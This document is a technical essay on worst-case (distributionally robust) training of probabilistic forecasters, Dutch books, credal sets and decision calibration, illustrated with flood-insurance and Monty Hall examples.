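None of these studies reports testing a model trained on a worst-case loss over distributions of data. Dragonevskiy's trader looks for the worst case over sets of bets instead. *RobustDebias* (2026) describes minimizing the average loss as the usual way to train large language models. The measurements therefore show that Dutch books can be made against models trained the usual way, but not whether worst-case training would add more.

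Some language models use worst-case training. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* considers a model trained on 90% news and 10% reviews that may later be used on any mixture of the two. *RobustDebias* treats sentences that mention gender, religion and so on as separate groups. A search found no studies that compare Dutch-book profits after average-case and worst-case training.

In theory, the effect could go either way. In the example of the two authors, the model forecasts 0.8 in formal language and 0.2 in informal language. Worst-case training that only adjusts the shares of formal and informal text leaves both forecasts unchanged, because neither depends on how common its style is. If the training can instead double the weight of any individual text, it raises the share of the less common opinion within each style from 0.2 to 0.4. The forecasts become 0.6 and 0.4, and the trader's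 profit falls from 0.3 to 0.1 per unit staked, so the model looks more coherent, but only because its forecasts have moved toward 0.5.

Pessimism can also create a Dutch book where there was none. The weather program that priced sun at 0.375 on one list and 0.5 on another let a trader gain 0.0625 per unit staked, although both prices came from the same credal set. A fair experiment would train one model twice on the same text, once for each objective, and ask both versions the same linked questions. It would also need to record how far the answers were from 0.5, since a model can lower its score just by giving answers closer to 0.5.

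## Pessimistic probabilities as inputs to later decisions

Most people use forecasts for decisions such as whether to insure a house, order a scan or close a road, rather than for trading. They usually treat the number they receive as an ordinary probability estimate. If worst-case training has shifted that number, they may take unnecessary precautions without knowing it.

### Buying cover at the wrong price

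Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner 1, and insurance against the whole loss costs 0.3. The homeowner should buy it whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.3. The true risk is 0.2, but a model trained on its worst losses outputs 0.39, as in the example by Löhr and colleagues. The homeowner therefore buys the insurance, paying 0.1 more than the average loss of 0.2. An insurer who knows the true risk can charge almost 0.39 and earn nearly 0.19 per policy on average.

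The homeowner loses only on average, to someone better informed. This isn't a sure loss, because they come out ahead if there is a flood. If the true risk is 0.39, the same purchase at 0.3 saves the homeowner 0.09 on average, and an insurer who charges 0.39 earns nothing on average. So whether the homeowner was exploited depends on whether the credal set was too wide, and nobody can tell that from the purchase alone.

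Since this model outputs 0.39 for every risk below 0.39, a homeowner who can get insurance for 0.3 will always buy it, even when the risk is 0.01 and they overpay by 0.29. At a price of 0.5, the homeowner makes the same choice as someone who knows the true risk, because the model moves forecasts toward 0.5 but never past it.

At high prices the homeowner makes the opposite error. If the risk is 0.8 and cover costs 0.7, the model outputs 0.61, so the homeowner goes without cover and loses 0.8 on average instead of 0.7. The training guarded against large penalties for bad forecasts rather than large losses from floods.

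### Caution added twice

Often a forecast passes through several programs, and more than one of them may plan for the worst. Take the reweighting rule that lets no outcome have more than 1/τ times its original probability. With τ = 0.5, one worst-case layer turns a risk of 0.2 into 0.4, and a second turns 0.4 into 0.8. After k layers, the risk is

min(1, p/τ^k)

Two layers of caution at 0.5 therefore have the same effect as one at 0.25, a setting that perhaps nobody would have chosen. The homeowner would now pay up to 0.8 for cover against a risk of 0.2.

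Layers of caution can also partly cancel. Suppose the true risk of a flood is 0.7 and τ is 0.8. A planning program that applied the rule directly to this risk would use 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. But if the forecasting model has already hedged under the logarithmic score, it reports 0.625, the allowed probability closest to 0.5, and the planning program raises this to only about 0.78. The model's hedging therefore makes the system less cautious about floods than it would be with the planning rule alone.

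A designer can combine two kinds of caution deliberately. The decision rule of Löhr and colleagues has a setting for each. The tail fraction τ guards against bad outcomes under a given distribution, and the level α determines how well a distribution must fit the data to stay in the credal set. If both are 1, the rule returns the ordinary forecast. As α approaches zero, the set grows to include every distribution, and the decision is then based on the worst outcome whatever τ is. Because both settings belong to one rule, an engineer can see and adjust their combined effect, which is much harder if two teams each add a safety margin without telling the other.

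### A hedge for one purpose

A correctly calculated pessimistic probability can still be wrong for the person who uses it. Suppose the credal set allows any flood risk from 0.2 to 0.8, a flood would cause a loss of 1, and full insurance costs 0.6. The forecast with the lowest worst-case logarithmic score is 0.5. A homeowner who relies on it declines the insurance and faces an expected loss of up to 0.8, whereas buying would have limited the loss to 0.6. A forecaster who knew about this decision could have reported 0.7, which would have led the homeowner to buy. But that report would mislead someone who gains from a flood, because their worst case is a risk of 0.2.

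The best hedge can differ even between two standard scoring rules. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example based on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host knows where a prize is and opens doors that don't hide it. The prize is behind one of four doors, with probability 1/3 each for doors 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for doors 3 and 4. The host opens either door 1 or doors 3 and 4 together. If the prize is behind door 2, the host can do either, and nobody knows how the host decides.

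| Probability of door 2 | Host opens door 1 | Host opens doors 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best hedge, logarithmic score | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best hedge, Brier score | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four doors. Someone who is scored by the Brier score but uses the logarithmic hedge has a worst-case expected penalty of 0.59 instead of 0.56. The difference is small, but the choice of hedge could reverse a decision that depends on whether the probability is above 0.35.

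In the original three-door puzzle, the hedge for either score assigns probability 1/3 to the contestant's door and 2/3 to the other closed door. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that when the host's possible messages have a suitable structure, as they do here, the same hedge is best for every loss that treats the outcomes alike. They also show that the logarithmic hedge is best for a gambler who reinvests everything each round, whatever the payoffs. So one hedge can sometimes suit several purposes, but whether it does has to be checked.

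### Which uses are safe

Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, asks what a probability distribution is good for when its user knows it may be false. A distribution is safe for a given use if, whichever member of the credal set is true, its predictions are as good on average as they would be if the distribution itself were true. There are several degrees of safety, from being reliable for every purpose to giving only the right average for one quantity.

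Suppose 90% of patients recover from an illness, and a test result may be related to recovery in any way. This is the same problem as predicting Y from X in the game against a bookmaker, and the answer is again to ignore the test result and predict 0.9. In Grünwald's terms, 0.9 is safe for a person whose payoff depends only on recovery and their own action. If they pay 0.8 for a ticket on every patient's recovery, their average gain matches the 0.1 per ticket they expect.

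But using 0.9 isn't safe if the offer depends on the test result. If one patient in ten tests positive, and those are exactly the patients who don't recover, a trader who offers tickets only on these patients takes 0.8 from the buyer every time. Similarly, a chooser can safely keep valuing the heads ticket at 0.5 if the trader will offer it whatever the referee announces, but not if the trader will do so after only one of the announcements.

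A second example uses samples from a bell curve with an unknown average. A statistician can treat the true average as if it had its own bell curve around the sample average. The 95% intervals calculated this way contain the true average 95% of the time, so the distribution is safe for calculating those intervals. Suppose the statistician can pay $1 for a bet that returns $2 if the true average is positive, and does so whenever the distribution gives that a probability above 50%. If the true average is negative in every experiment, the statistician bets only when the sample average is misleadingly positive, and loses every bet.

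By this standard, the report of 0.39 is not safe for the homeowner's choice, because it leads them to expect a loss of 0.39 without cover when the true figure is 0.2. If the credal set contains the true risk, the report still supports the weaker claim that the average loss without cover is at most 0.39. This helps someone who needs such a limit, but not someone who has to compare the loss with a price. Grünwald imagines every statistical analysis coming with a statement of the inferences it can safely support, but admits that the theory is still too complicated for this. For a hedged forecast, even a label such as "upper limit on flood risk, not for pricing" would help.

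### When trusting the forecast is the cautious choice

A cautious user may not need a hedged forecast. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows only that a model's forecasts pass certain calibration checks. Full calibration would justify acting on the forecasts, but it is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed grows exponentially with their number.

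Decision calibration is much easier. It sorts the cases by the action the user would choose if the forecasts were true, and requires the average forecast in each group to equal the frequency of the event. In symbols, for every action a,

E[1_a(f)(Y − f)] = 0

where f is the forecast, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and 1_a(f) is 1 if the user would choose a on the basis of f and 0 otherwise.

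The homeowner has two actions, so two checks are enough. Suppose the model reports 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and cover again costs 0.3, so the homeowner buys it only after the two higher forecasts. The model passes both checks if floods occur in 15% of the uncovered cases and 50% of the covered ones, matching the average forecast in each group. The forecasts needn't be calibrated individually. For example, floods could follow 30% of the forecasts of 0.1 and none of the forecasts of 0.2.

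Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for a user who knows only that the forecasts pass these checks, taking the forecasts at face value is the maxmin choice. It gives the highest worst-case expected utility of any rule for turning forecasts into actions.

The proof has two steps. First, a user who trusts the forecasts takes the same action throughout each group, so their expected utility depends only on how often the event happens in that group, which the checks fix. The homeowner pays 0.3 in half the cases and loses 0.15 on average in the other half, so their average cost is 0.225, whatever the frequencies after individual forecasts. Second, every forecast may be exactly right, and in that case no rule has a lower average cost. Any other rule therefore has a worst case at least this bad.

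A model can serve several users if it passes the checks for each of them. Someone who can buy cover at 0.5 would cover different cases and so needs different checks, which means there is no guarantee for a future user whose aims are unknown. If the model narrowly misses the checks, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the error and the number of actions. The hedged forecast fails the homeowner's checks badly, because it averages 0.39 in the covered cases, while the frequency of floods in those cases is 0.2.

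### Good guarantees and good decisions

Even when the theorem applies, a user with more information might do better by not always trusting the forecasts. Suppose floods follow 10% of the forecasts of 0.4 and 90% of the forecasts of 0.6. The average is still 50%, so the model passes. But a homeowner who knew these frequencies would stop buying cover after a forecast of 0.4 and save 0.2 on average each time.

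*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) distinguishes errors in estimating how well the chosen plan will do from the gap in performance between that plan and the best one. Checking the average forecast error weighted by how much the chosen plan's payoff depends on the outcome is enough to rule out the first kind of error on average.

A homeowner with full cover pays the same whether or not there is a flood, so the weight is zero. A model that always reports a flood probability of 0.39 therefore passes this single check when cover costs 0.3. The homeowner buys cover and correctly predicts a cost of 0.3, but overpays by 0.1 if the true risk is 0.2. The separate checks for each action would have revealed the error. If a model passes those, the user can't do better on average by replacing one action with another throughout a group.

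Preciado also studies how evidence of calibration can go out of date. Suppose a model reports a flood risk of 0.2 in two neighborhoods where the true risks are 0.1 and 0.3. The model is calibrated if each neighborhood has half the homes. If 90% of new customers live in the riskier neighborhood, floods will follow 28% of the forecasts, although neither the model nor the local risks have changed.

The remedy is to add checks that cover every mix of cases in a chosen range. In a simulation with 240 types of case, three added checks covered the whole range, and two removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error. Reweighting during training also guards against changes in the mix of cases, but it changes the forecasts. The added checks do not change accurate forecasts, though they work only if the risk within each type of case stays the same.

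### What weaker checks require

When the forecasts pass only weaker checks, a cautious user may have to choose the best action for the least favorable frequencies that the checks allow, rather than for the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues show how to find those frequencies.

Suppose the homeowner knows only that the forecasts below 0.5 are right on average, and so are those above 0.5. The forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 have an average of 0.23, so the homeowner should go without cover after all three, even after a forecast of 0.4. The worst case is that the flood risk is the same after all three, because the homeowner then gains nothing by treating them differently. If the forecasts are right only on average over all cases, the homeowner should act on the overall average of 0.325 and always buy cover. If the forecasts haven't been checked at all, a flood could be certain, so the homeowner should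 also always buy.

Many ordinary neural networks pass a weak check: their forecast errors have no linear relationship with their forecasts. This holds when the last layer is linear and training has fully minimized the squared error with respect to that layer. Kiyani and colleagues built a cautious decision rule from this fact and tested it on staffing for a bike-sharing service and investment in California housing.

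| Average utility | Trusting the forecast | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The worst-case rows use the outcomes that are worst for someone who trusts the forecast, among those that still satisfy the check. The cautious rule lost 2% to 4% of average utility on ordinary data and gained 5% to 7% in the worst case. Because the caution was in the decision rule, the forecasts stayed the same for anyone else who needed them.

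### Combining calibrated forecasters

Calibrated forecasts can be more informative together than separately. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters over a period split into three equal parts.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
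| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from calibration alone. Forecaster 2 announces 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Forecaster 1 announces 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days. The rain in the first third already accounts for that total, so there is none in the middle third.

Suppose someone can pay 0.3 a day for insurance against a loss of 1 from rain. Relying on either forecaster alone, they would buy it every day, because both 1/3 and 2/3 are above 0.3. Averaging the two forecasts wouldn't help, since the average for the middle third is also 1/3. Someone who combines the two calibration conditions can skip the insurance in the middle third and reduce the average cost from 0.3 to 0.2 a day.

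Usually the conditions leave a range of possible frequencies. Guo and colleagues then apply the maxmin rule to all the frequencies that would make every forecaster calibrated, which they can do with a linear program. They prove that if the forecasters are exactly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least as high as that from following the best single forecaster. It can be lower than the payoff of someone who also knows how the forecasters get their information, as in one example where the two payoffs are 1.64 and 1.67 a day. The user can also learn to do nearly this well without seeing any outcomes if each day's set of forecasts comes from the same distribution.

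Hedging makes this inference unreliable. If both forecasters reported 0.45 instead of 1/3 and 0.55 instead of 2/3, a user who believed them calibrated would conclude that it rains on 35% of days in the middle third (0.45 × 2 − 0.55) and would buy cover for a period with no rain.

### Three designs

A designer can give the user a hedged number, a calibrated number or the whole credal set. Suppose the evidence allows any flood risk from 0.1 to 0.39 for a particular house, and floods follow 20% of the calibrated model's forecasts of 0.2. The homeowner can buy flood insurance for 0.3, and someone without a house can buy a ticket for 0.3 that pays 1 if there is a flood.

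| | Hedged number: 0.39 | Calibrated number: 0.2 | Whole set: 0.1 to 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover for the homeowner | Buy | Decline | Buy |
| Ticket for someone without a house | Buy | Decline | Decline |

The cover and the ticket pay the same amount in each state, but a flood hurts only the homeowner. A maxmin chooser with the whole set of probabilities therefore uses 0.39 to value the cover and 0.1 to value the ticket. The hedged number is the same for both purchases, so the caution that leads the homeowner to buy cover also leads the other buyer to gamble on a flood. The calibrated number is also the same for both, and its guarantee applies to the average over many houses, so this particular homeowner may still face a risk of 0.39.

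It also matters that the user makes only one maxmin decision. Suppose one division of a company loses 1 if the river floods, and another, which needs floodwater for its fields, loses 1 if it doesn't. If each plans for its own worst case, the first will pay 0.35 for cover because the probability of a flood could be as high as 0.39, and the second will pay 0.85 because the probability of no flood could be as high as 0.9. The company then spends 1.20 to avoid a certain total loss of 1, so it is 0.20 worse off in every state than if it had bought nothing. A program that makes one maxmin decision for the whole company buys neither policy, because the total loss is 1 whether or not the river floods. Giving both divisions the same single probability would also prevent the sure loss, as de Finetti's theorem implies.

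Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, argues that the right design depends on what the user wants and knows. A user who cares about average results can act on a calibrated probability. When there is little data and no good reason to assume a particular kind of model, Simeone recommends a credal set and a worst-case decision. A user who wants a guarantee that holds with, for example, 90% probability needs only a list of outcomes whose total probability is at least 90%, and can plan for the worst outcome on it. If the flood risk is 5%, the list can leave out floods and the homeowner can skip flood cover, but if the risk is 20%, the list has to include floods.

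A calibrated probability is the easiest to share among many programs, but someone must keep checking it against outcomes. The whole set of probabilities suits a single program that makes the final decision with little evidence. A hedged probability makes sense when the forecaster knows which decision it will be used for and no later program will hedge it again.
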